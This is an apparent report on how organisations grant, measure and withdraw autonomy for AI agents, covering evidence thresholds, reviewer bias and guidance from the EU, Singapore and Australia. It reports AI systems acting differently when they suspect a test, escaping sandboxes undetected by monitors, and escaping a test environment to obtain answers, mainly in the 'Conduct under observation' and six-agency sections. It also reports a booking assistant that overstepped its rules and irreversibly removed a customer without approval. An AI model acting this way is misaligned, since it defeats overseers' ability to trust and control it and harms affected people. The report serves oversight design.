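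The rules for demotion are much less detailed. For a Principal, "any significant incident triggers automatic demotion", but the Alliance's article doesn't define a significant incident or specify how far the agent is demoted. At every level, the system must be able to fall back to a lower one when something goes wrong, but the article sets no trigger for Interns, Juniors or Seniors.

### The healthcare example

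The Alliance supports this with the case of a healthcare IT team whose agent observed for two weeks, then became a Junior and proposed fixes that people had to approve. For four weeks, the team tracked the quality of the agent's recommendations, the effort of reviewing them and the incident rate. By the end of the first month, reviewers had approved more than 95% of the recommendations unchanged.

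A reader can verify almost none of this. The Alliance doesn't name the team or give the number of recommendations, the review effort or the incident rate that the team measured. The number of recommendations matters because if there were 40 and reviewers approved 39, the long-run approval rate could still be as low as 89%. The Alliance also doesn't report whether anyone checked that the approved fixes were right. Its account covers the agent only up to the human-approval level, so it contains no evidence about how the agent behaved once it could act alone.

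### When the score measures the reviewer

The Alliance describes the 95% threshold as accuracy in its gate table but as the "recommendation acceptance rate" in its description of the Junior level. Accuracy is the share of recommendations that were right, and the acceptance rate is the share that a reviewer approved. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests. If the shop's clerk approved refunds at that rate whatever the agent proposed, good and bad agents would both usually meet the threshold.

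An agent's acceptance rate can hide a high error rate even when the clerk reviewing its refunds catches some mistakes. Suppose the clerk refuses one bad refund in seven, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, and also refuses 2% of good ones. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has an acceptance rate of 97.9%, and one that is wrong 20% of the time still passes with 95.5%. If the clerk caught every bad refund, the second agent's rate would be 78.4% and it would clearly fail.

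The threshold also encourages careless review, since a team can get its agent promoted sooner by objecting less. A better measure comes from a second person who rechecks a random sample of refunds against the original records without seeing the clerk's decisions. Planting false claims would also help.

Even a correct overall accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter. The blog tianpan.co gives the example of an agent that is 99% accurate when it reads data but wrong 15% of the time when it changes something. If 950 of its 1,000 actions are reads, it makes about 17 mistakes and scores 98.3% overall. The shop should therefore measure accuracy on refunds separately from order lookups. It should also consider the number of errors, since a Senior agent that is 95% accurate would make ten wrong payments an hour if it handled 200 refunds an hour.

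### How many clean actions are enough

Suppose the agent has issued *n* refunds and every one was right. If each refund independently had a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of a perfect record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a failure rate is implausibly high if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

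| Refunds without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Working days needed at 50 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Less than 1 |
| 300 | 1% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 600 |

Four working weeks of refunds without an error would support a claim of 99% accuracy, but not a claim that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 refunds. The second claim would require about 30,000 refunds with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

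A minimum period in weeks provides little evidence about actions that an agent takes rarely. If a security agent proposes to cut off a server once a week, four weeks without a failure cover only four actions, and its failure rate could still be as high as 53%. tianpan.co avoids this problem by requiring 500 operations or 30 days, whichever takes longer. However, its example threshold is an error rate below 0.5%, which would take about 600 operations without an error to show, while 500 can show only that the rate is below 0.6%.

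The arithmetic assumes that refunds are independent and that someone notices every failure, and both assumptions often fail. Five thousand refunds for one recalled lamp are nearly the same case repeated, so they reveal little about how the agent handles a disputed delivery. If the shop's checks catch only one bad refund in seven, 30,000 refunds with no known failure show only that the failure rate is below about 7 in 10,000.

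Properly checking 30,000 refunds at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days. Few shops would do this for small payments, and they don't need to. If the agent is wrong at most 1% of the time and no refund exceeds $50, errors cost at most 50 cents per refund on average. Two minutes of a clerk's time at $24 an hour costs 80 cents. After 300 clean refunds, checking every later refund would cost more than it could save, provided the other limits on losses are in place.

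### Lowering a level

The organisation can demote an agent on weaker evidence than it needs for promotion, because an unnecessary demotion usually does less harm than a fault that continues. *The Digital Apprentice* makes promotion harder than demotion. Promoting a skill beyond the lowest working level requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, while software demotes the skill automatically when quality drops. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, demotes an agent only for the category of incident in which it has failed too often. An agent demoted for mishandling router faults would keep its existing level for full disks.

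A draft hosted by the IETF, the internet standards body, instead proposes that software turn an agent's history into recommendations and that people decide whether to raise or lower its authority. Human review protects against demotions based on misleading data, but a faulty agent would keep working overnight until someone read the recommendation.

tianpan.co suggests automatically returning an agent to its previous level if errors exceed 5% within an hour, if human overrides double within four hours, or if one transaction exceeds a fixed ceiling. The hourly rule would cause false alarms when an agent handles few transactions. At ten refunds an hour, a single mistake is a 10% error rate, so an agent that is wrong only 1% of the time would be demoted in about one hour out of ten. Also requiring a minimum number of errors, such as three, would prevent most of these false alarms.

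An agent whose score hovers around a threshold could keep changing levels. AWS describes a system in which an agent must score five points above a level's floor to enter it, and drops out when its score falls to the floor. If the floor is 80, the agent enters at 85 and stays if its score slips to 81. The system demotes an agent immediately if there are signs that someone has planted hidden instructions.

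Demotion creates problems that the shop must plan for. If the agent was issuing 200 refunds an hour, returning it to human approval creates almost seven hours of careful review for every hour it runs. Without spare staff, customers wait or the clerk starts approving refunds without reading them. Shajari adds that an attacker could exploit a sensitive trigger by producing false signs of trouble until the agent loses its authority. The shop can limit this by returning only the affected kind of refund to human approval, and by seeking corroboration when the evidence is ambiguous.

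### Why a good record expires

An agent's track record is evidence about the system that produced it, under the conditions in which that system worked. But the shop may keep the same name for its agent for two years while almost everything about the underlying system changes.

An agent's record of correct refunds no longer shows how it will perform once its model, tools, data or customers change. A new model may read the refund policy differently. If the payment tool starts counting in cents, a correct request for 180 dollars becomes a payment of $1.80. If the courier introduces a new code for "left with a neighbour", the agent may take it to mean "lost". The customers can also change while the agent and its data stay the same, for instance when a fraud ring discovers the shop.

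*Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, reassesses an agent after a model upgrade by replaying stored tasks. The agent loses its level if a measure such as its error rate crosses a set limit. Replay is much faster than another four weeks of supervised work but, like shadow operation, can't show the effects of decisions that differ from the original ones.

Very strong safety claims are hard to sustain because the evidence for them expires when the model changes. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, a clerk who needs 125 working days to check 30,000 refunds will never finish before the evidence goes out of date. But discarding the whole record after every small change would keep the agent at its lowest level permanently, so the organisation needs a way to tell which changes matter.

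### Recomputing permission from evidence that still applies

Shajari's method, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, published in November 2026, starts by distinguishing valid evidence from applicable evidence. A test report is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired, and applicable if the conditions it covered still hold. For example, a genuine report on last year's model may not apply to this year's.

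A person first sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Each piece of evidence is recorded with the conditions it depends on, such as a model version or a range of market volatility. Valid, applicable evidence supports claims, for example that the agent can trade safely by itself. The organisation's policy turns the supported claims into limits, which cannot exceed the ceiling. When something changes, the software looks up which evidence depended on it and recalculates the limits. The separate check for outdated orders then stops any trade the agent queued under the old limits.

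Shajari tested this on a prototype that trades through a simulated broker. The agent began at A3, where it could on its own place live orders of up to $10,000, although its ceiling was $30,000.

| What the test changed | Effect on the agent's authority |
|---|---|
| The market entered a state that the agent's evaluation hadn't covered | It fell to A1: no live orders, and proposals for simulated orders of up to $1,000, subject to human approval |
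| The market returned to normal | The software restored its authority |
| A different model replaced the evaluated one | Its authority fell, by an amount the paper doesn't report |
| The colour theme of the dashboard | None |
| The market changed as before, but under a more risk-tolerant policy | It stayed at A3, with live orders of up to $5,000 |

The first result is the most useful, since nobody had changed the agent. It lost authority because its evidence covered only normal markets. The last result shows why such a system should not be treated as objective. With identical evidence, one policy withdrew live trading and the other kept it, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

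The tests show that the software follows its own rules, but not that those rules prevent losses. The same researcher designed the method, the prototype and the scenarios, and the method has been tried only in trading. In the tests, the agent recovered authority it had held before, but it never rose from a low starting level because of new evidence. None of the tests included an agent that learns as it works. The method also requires someone to record what each piece of evidence assumes. If the shop never recorded that its refund tests assumed the courier's old codes, a new code would not change the agent's limits.

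For agents that do change themselves, Shajari suggests three responses. The organisation can return the agent to approval or a sandbox until it has new evidence, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep all of them if the earlier tests explicitly covered that kind of change. After a payment tool update, the shop might choose the second response, sending refund requests back to the clerk while the agent continues to answer delivery questions.

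### Conduct under observation

Promotion rules rely on an agent behaving the same way when fewer people are watching. During its four weeks as a Junior, the refund agent may be able to tell from its instructions or the clerk's refusals that a person sees every proposal. Those signs disappear once it becomes a Senior.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence in December 2026 that recent models often think about being watched. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model that considers this may not conclude that it is being tested, and may not act differently if it does.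 But the figure makes it unsafe to assume that a model that behaved well in a test believed the stakes were real.

A small experiment suggests that an agent's belief that it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. The rate fell to 7% when the researcher added an opening line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial task that invites cheating. If the pattern holds more widely, an agent that recognises a trial would cheat several times less often during it than in normal use.

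Developers' own tests don't settle the question. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts in its audit, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly reported whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people outside a security test while taking part in it. Newer models behaved better in reruns, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

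Bad conduct in a test is easier to interpret than good conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the targets as simulated. A serious failure under observation should therefore block an agent's promotion, while a clean record should count for less than its length suggests.

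The shop can reduce the problem by making observed and unobserved work look the same. After the agent has paid a day's refunds, software can pick 50 at random for a full check. The agent can't behave better on those 50, because nobody had chosen them when it acted. The check catches only misconduct that leaves a trace. In another AISI test, researchers told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. These figures show that an empty incident log is weaker evidence of good behavior when the model is more capable, but they don't predict what a refund agent would do, because safeguards were off and escape was the assigned task.

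### The dispute over earned autonomy

Supporters of earned autonomy argue that fixing an agent's level on its first day is worse, because the company has to guess how the agent will handle real work. tianpan.co recommends that every agent start by only making suggestions, however well it did in evaluation, because real operations almost never match the test set. The company can then give the agent more freedom in small steps, such as from refunds under $50 to refunds under $100 and then $200, with the agent building a new record at each stage. Early mistakes do little damage, and staff learn what normal work looks like before they stop seeing all of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and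 repeated authorisation.

Shajari compares raising an agent's level to giving a new employee more responsibility. The comparison is helpful, but unlike a promoted employee, the agent may later be running on a different model, and its competence transfers less reliably. A trading agent that does well with simulated money hasn't shown that it can cope when its own orders move the price or the broker fills only half of an order. Shajari therefore wants separate evidence for each kind of authority, gathered by systems the agent can't alter.

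Critics of basing an agent's level only on its record hold that some actions should always require approval. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for companies run largely by agents, lets a sales agent assess potential customers autonomously but keeps its contract negotiations in shadow mode. Legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a set amount require approval however well the agent performs elsewhere. The design does not specify how results should otherwise raise or lower a skill's level.

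One argument for permanent approval is that companies rarely make the decisions that could ruin them, so an agent can't build up enough of a record on those decisions to justify acting alone. Approval can also be worth its cost on large payments, even after a long clean record. If an agent has made 30,000 clean payments, its failure rate is at the upper bound of 1 in 10,000, and a reviewer catches half of all bad payments, an 80-cent review pays for itself on any payment above $16,000. If the reviewer catches only one in seven, the threshold rises to $56,000. For a $50 refund, review stopped being worthwhile long before the agent reached 30,000 clean payments.

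Other reasons for always requiring human approval are unrelated to error rates. A job applicant or a business partner may be entitled to a decision from someone who can explain it and answer for it, however good the agent's record is. The strongest objection is that a permanent approval requirement can become a formality, as it did for testers who approved most dangerous commands. That is a reason to require approval for only a short list of actions, rather than to remove the requirement once an agent has a good record.

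Systems that combine trust and risk into one score can unintentionally let a long good record cancel out the danger of a situation. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a rule that adds 0.5 times trust to 0.3 times stability, then subtracts 0.2 times risk, with each measured from 0 to 1. An agent with perfect trust and stability scores 0.6 even at maximum risk, the same as an agent with perfect stability, trust of 0.6 and no risk. The simulation attaches no real permissions to its levels, but a company that did so would need a separate rule for its most serious actions.

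Evidence can move an agent's limits only below Shajari's ceiling. Human approval is then a temporary default for frequent, low-stakes actions that staff can check, and a permanent rule for rare, high-stakes ones. The shop could use its agent's record to move the limit on refunds without approval between $50 and $200, but only the head of customer service could change the $200 ceiling.

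## Autonomy levels in official guidance and company rules

An organisation that sets levels for its agents may also have to take account of official rules. The four main official texts of 2026 come from a group of cybersecurity agencies, Singapore, the European Union and Australia. Only the EU's text is law, and its rules on human oversight don't apply until December 2027. All four call for human oversight, but none requires a person to approve every consequential action.

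### Joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. It makes recommendations, with no penalty for ignoring them.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives first, such as eliminating a low-value process instead of handing it to an agent.

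The agencies ask organisations to classify each action by its likely impact, its reversibility and the probability of an error, but they don't define "low-risk" and leave each organisation to set the threshold. A refund agent moves money and reads customers' addresses, so a cautious shop might decide not to use one at all. Another shop might consider refunds below €50 low-risk because it can afford to lose the money.

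Within the tasks it allows, the organisation should widen an agent's access and autonomy step by step. It might start the agent in a sandbox, evaluate it continuously, and then give it more freedom, or less after failures. The agencies set no minimum period or accuracy, but the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework sets both for promotion to its higher levels.

High-impact actions need a person's approval beforehand. The agencies list system resets, the deletion of critical records and "network egress", meaning data leaving the organisation's network, as examples of where to require approval. Requests to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person reviews them. Read literally, the network example would cover every email the refund agent sends to a customer, so the shop would have to decide which outgoing data could do serious harm.

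The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. A shop that tells its agent to "ask a clerk if you are unsure" has left that decision to the agent, which won't ask if it is confident but mistaken. The agencies want agents to stop and call for a person in uncertain situations as well as at the fixed approval points.

The agencies accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but for high-stakes actions they also want a person's approval. By that reasoning, a company could let agents approve routine changes to a test server, but a person would also have to approve the deletion of customer records.

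One of the agencies' scenarios shows how an attacker could get around an approval step. An organisation gives a customer-support agent broad access and checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to the agent, uses the old permissions to call sensitive account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A clerk who approves the support agent's proposals can't prevent this if the refund agent can pay without approval. The agencies therefore recommend checking an agent's authority at every request and separating agents from one another.

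The Australian agency has since applied the guidance to two incidents. In the first, in July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to obtain the answers to their test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and repeated that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature.

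The second incident involved a gym's booking system. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), ABC News reported in August that an AI assistant had altered the system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it couldn't reverse the removal. The agency responded by advising individuals, too, to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions. Most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk, but one action within that task caused the harm, so an organisation that classifies only whole tasks could miss the step that needs approval.

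### Singapore's approval checkpoints

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives more detail on how approval should work. It is voluntary and covers organisations that build their own agents or buy them. After more than 60 companies commented on the first version, IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June.

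IMDA wants organisations to limit an agent before they decide how to supervise it. An agent should have only the tools and data it needs, follow a set procedure where one exists, and run where a fault can't spread. IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to instructions in a prompt. It also advises against letting users give an agent more access than they have themselves. A temporary worker who can't open payroll records, for example, couldn't have an agent open them.

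The framework describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues' user roles:

- **Agent proposes, human operates:** a person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate:** the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves:** the agent needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
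- **Agent operates, human observes:** the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterward.

IMDA doesn't make any of these degrees the default. A refund agent that pays up to €50 without approval would fall under the third degree. But IMDA lists payments and outgoing messages among the irreversible actions for which an organisation could require approval. A shop that adopted the whole list would have a clerk approve every refund and every email. The list is a set of suggestions, so the framework leaves the shop to decide whether the agent can pay small refunds alone.

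Two other suggestions help with cases nobody planned for. An organisation can require approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It can also deny an action by default if no approval policy covers it or its approvers can't be reached. Denying by default is stricter than requiring human approval by default. If the shop forgot to classify its new voucher tool, the agent couldn't issue vouchers until someone wrote a rule for them.

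To counter automation bias, IMDA recommends that organisations audit their reviewers as well as their agents. An organisation can track how often each reviewer rejects or changes an action, how long decisions take, and which reviewers' patterns differ from the rest. A low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean that a reviewer is approving requests without reading them.

Managers can use these measures, like approval rates, to decide where to look, but not to judge whether a reviewer is any good, since an experienced clerk may recognise an honest claim in seconds. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject. A clerk who has to write why a €1,800 refund is due will probably open the order record, at least until they get into the habit of using stock phrases.

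### Companies that tier autonomy by risk

The clearest of IMDA's company case studies on autonomy levels comes from Dayos, which automates business software. Before replacing its own IT ticketing system with an agent, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

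| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolve the ticket once the user who sent it confirms; no engineer takes part |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

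Higher tier numbers mean less autonomy, the reverse of most autonomy scales, so the agent has the least autonomy on Tier 3 tickets. The third question, whether review is realistic, is a valuable addition because it stops a company from relying on approvals that nobody has time to give. A reviewer also audits a sample of Tier 1 tickets every two weeks.

Tier 1 is the weak point because if an impostor requests a password reset, the agent asks the impostor to confirm it. Dayos treats all Tier 1 actions as reversible, but while an engineer can later reset the password again, they can't take back data that the impostor has already copied. The line between an "access request" in Tier 1 and a "permission modification" in Tier 3 also needs a precise definition. Dayos reports that the change saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but not how often the agent mishandles Tier 1 tickets.

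The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, uses five levels of "agency" to decide how much scrutiny a proposed agent gets. The levels reflect an agent's permissions, its data and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's system architects and may need testing. Before enabling the highest levels, MSD is adding software that enforces its policies while agents run. This is a sensible use of a scale because it determines how much review an agent needs before deployment as well as what the agent may do afterward.

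In two financial cases, people exercise control at different points. At Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, agents read clients' tax and company documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. The agents start only when a set workflow triggers them, and staff make every decision. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, lets an agent run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expenses and the largest total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. One approval therefore covers a month of salaries, even though IMDA lists payments as a possible checkpoint. Approving limits instead of each payment is easier to defend for payroll than for refunds, because the company knows beforehand roughly what it owes.

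### Effective oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, but only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These are mainly systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of regulated products. The classification depends chiefly on what a system is for, not on how autonomous it is. A tool that only ranks job applicants can therefore fall under Article 14, while a shop's refund agent normally won't, even if it issues refunds without human approval.

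The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must, as appropriate, be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

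According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use such a system must in turn assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who isn't allowed to reject the system's proposals would lack the necessary authority.

A duty of effective oversight differs from a duty to approve each action. Suppose two companies use an agent to screen 400 job applications. At the first, a recruiter must approve every rejection and spends three seconds on each application. At the second, the agent sorts the applications by itself, but no rejection goes out for three days, while a trained recruiter sees the agent's reasons, checks the borderline cases and a random sample, and can reverse any decision or stop the agent.

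The first company would satisfy a rule that a person must approve each rejection, but it would have trouble showing that its recruiter can interpret the output or resist automation bias. The second could plausibly satisfy Article 14 without requiring approval for each action. However, the power to reverse a decision doesn't help once the effect is permanent, so a company may need approval or a veto window for irreversible actions to make its oversight effective.

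The Act requires human approval only when a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd. The organisation may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

None of these rules apply yet, because the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the sections of the Act that contain Articles 14 and 26. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated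 products.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Companies that follow an official standard get a legal presumption that they comply. Until there is a standard for human oversight, companies have to work out for themselves what "effective" oversight requires.

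### Australia's guidance for government agencies

Australia has separate guidance for its public service, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, published on 4 June 2026. The addendum is described as "best practice guidance", and government agencies are "expected to apply" it together with the main standard. GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard* reported that agencies were "encouraged" to begin applying the main standard. The word "must" in the addendum therefore sets a strong expectation inside government but doesn't create a law.

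The Digital Transformation Agency describes three modes of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves sensitive actions, such as payments, entitlement decisions and mass notifications, before the agent takes them. With a human on the loop, a person supervises in real time and can pause or override the agent. With a human out of the loop, people only audit the agent periodically and check samples of its work.

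The addendum's binding requirements are stricter on supervision than this list of modes, but looser on approval. The Digital Transformation Agency says agencies "must" keep a human in or on the loop, which appears to rule out the third mode. For irreversible or high-risk actions, agencies need a way for people to intervene, but the addendum doesn't say that approval has to come first. An agency could read this as permission to let an agent send benefit payments while an official monitors it. However, the list of modes gives payments as an example of actions to approve beforehand.

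The looser reading is also hard to reconcile with the advice of the six cybersecurity agencies, which want prior approval for high-impact actions. The safest course for a department is to have a person approve payments and entitlements, and to use live supervision for frequent actions that staff can reverse, such as routing enquiries. If an agent routes 2,000 enquiries an hour, nobody can follow each one, so the supervisor needs alerts and a way to stop the agent.

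The addendum also ties autonomy to data. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to confirm that their data is good and secure enough for the planned level of autonomy before they go beyond early design or experiments. Some outdated addresses are tolerable if an official reads an agent's draft letters, but not if the agent sends the letters itself. The Digital Transformation Agency also requires agencies to monitor running agents continuously, including for any drift from their original goals.

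### The four texts compared

| | Joint guidance of the six agencies | Singapore's framework | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Australia's addendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Advice | Voluntary | Law, applicable from 2 December 2027 | Expected of government agencies |
| Named levels | None | Four degrees of human involvement | None | Three modes of oversight |
| Default level | None; agents should stop and ask when uncertain | None; suggests denying actions that no policy covers | None | A human in or on the loop |
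| Actions that always need a person | High-impact actions, as designers or operators define them | None fixed; suggests high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions | Acting on a remote biometric match, with exceptions | None clearly; people must be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions |
| Evidence for more autonomy | Continuous evaluation, with no threshold | Tests, gradual release and monitoring, with no threshold | None specified | Data fit for the level of autonomy |

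These texts give some support to human approval as a default, but only for part of an agent's work. The joint guidance requires it for high-impact actions, and Singapore's suggestion of denying unclassified actions is stricter. All four allow an agent to take routine actions alone when staff can check and reverse them.

None of these texts sets a number that an agent must reach before it gets more freedom. This is understandable, because 99% accuracy might be ample for sorting enquiries but disastrous for deleting records. However, two organisations can follow the same guidance and choose very different levels of autonomy. The texts also depend on reviewers recognising bad actions, but the testers in Anthropic's test often failed to do so and approved most of the dangerous commands.

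### From OpenAI's 2023 paper to settings for a whole organisation

Much of this advice goes back to *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023. It proposes seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. An organisation should test whether an agent suits the task, limit its actions and require approval for the most important ones, and give it cautious default behaviour. People should be able to see what the agent is doing, monitor it automatically, trace its actions to someone responsible, and shut it down.

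The paper already raised the main objection to approval, that users might agree to requests without considering them properly. It offered the practices as a starting point and listed many open questions about them. Three years later, the official texts repeat most of the list, while OpenAI itself lets Codex users delegate approvals to a reviewing model.

Some products, including Claude Code, let an administrator set the autonomy level for everyone, so that individual employees can't switch off a company rule. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, lets the user or the organisation set the default for each project. For example, file edits might need no approval in a prototype with no access to live systems, but require it in a project that holds passwords or customer data.

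By default, Tencent's CodeBuddy can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them or run shell commands. As in Claude Code, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. To limit the danger of permanent approvals, CodeBuddy checks for suspicious commands. For example, if a developer has allowed a command that downloads documentation and the agent later adds a second command that writes a file, CodeBuddy can ask again, but only if it recognises the addition as suspicious.

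Other organisation-wide rules restrict where agents can act. MSD buys software from many suppliers whose products now include agents, and by default it confines each agent to its own supplier's platform. An agent in a human resources product, for example, couldn't change a record in the finance system. MSD reasons that suppliers test agents within their own products but may not have tested what happens between products.

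Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, introduced coding agents in October 2025 under similar limits. At first only its own employees could use them, only on low-risk systems, and without connections to outside tools. In the second phase it is extending them to other government agencies and then to contractors. It also lets users choose a sandbox in which the agent can run some commands without constant approval requests, to reduce the load on approvers. GovTech began both changes only after it had added central logging and tested its safeguards against attack.

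### How many companies keep a person involved

In a KPMG (2026) survey from the first quarter of 2026, 63% of organisations required a person to validate agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier.

That differs from human approval before each action. In the following quarter, KPMG (2026) described companies' leading planned safeguard as one in which a person validates outputs "but does not oversee each agentic action or decision". A shop could give that answer if a clerk read its refund agent's report on Friday, after the agent had paid the refunds on Monday. The rise from 22% to 63% therefore shows growing concern about agents' work, but doesn't measure how many companies keep their agents at the human-approval level.

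Cybersecurity Dive reported a more relevant figure from a KPMG survey, in which 43% of businesses had marked out high-risk uses where they wouldn't let agents act autonomously. The other 57% don't necessarily allow autonomous action in such uses, since some may have no high-risk uses for agents, or no agents at all. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) found that only 53% of organisations were deploying agents in the second quarter.

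KPMG found similar results in an earlier quarterly survey, where 60% of the 130 respondents didn't let agents reach sensitive data without human oversight, and nearly half kept a person in the loop in high-risk workflows. With so few respondents, the 60% could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction, even if the sample was perfectly random. The respondents were also business leaders describing their company's policy, and practice can drift far from a cautious default, as it has among Claude Code's users.

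Validating outputs may also reveal less as companies connect their agents. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the share of organisations coordinating several agents across workflows rose from 9% to 18%, while the share deploying agents at all hardly changed. If one agent reads a complaint, a second decides on the refund and a third pays it, a clerk who checks only the final message to the customer does not see the decisions that led to the payment.

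## How many levels to use, and whether one scale is enough

No official text requires a particular set of levels, so each organisation must choose how many to use. The shortest practical scheme has two levels. At the first, the agent only observes. At the second, it can take consequential actions once a person has approved them. Scales with four to six levels add bounded autonomy and usually one or more higher levels. Some researchers think it is a mistake to measure autonomy on a single scale, whatever its length.

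### The case for two levels

A two-level scheme is easy to enforce. The shop's software only has to block any consequential action that has no matching approval from a person. The scheme is also easy to audit. If the payment system lists 1,000 refunds and the approval log contains 998 approvals, two refunds broke the rule. If the shop allows bounded autonomy, the auditor must also check whether each unapproved refund and the day's total were below their limits, and whether a customer split one large claim into several small ones.

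Fewer levels also mean fewer boundaries to argue about. A two-level scheme has one boundary, compared with five in a six-level scheme. With two levels, staff may still disagree about whether an internal note on an order counts as a consequential action, but they don't also have to decide when a bounded task becomes a broad one.

Short scales are also easier for the people who work under them. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, a paper from MIT's AgeLab, proposes just two labels for automated cars, "driving" and "riding", because consumers are often confused about what their cars can do. Similarly, a refund clerk needs to know whether a payment is waiting for a decision, and the clerk's screen could show only that, even if the engineers use a longer scale.

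### What two levels leave out

Many agents already in use fit neither level, such as the refund agent that pays up to €50 on its own and Codex when it edits files inside its sandbox. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for software engineers, describes it as typical of the field to hand an agent a bounded task while the developer stays nearby but mostly uninvolved. A company with a two-level policy would have to ban this way of working or ignore it.

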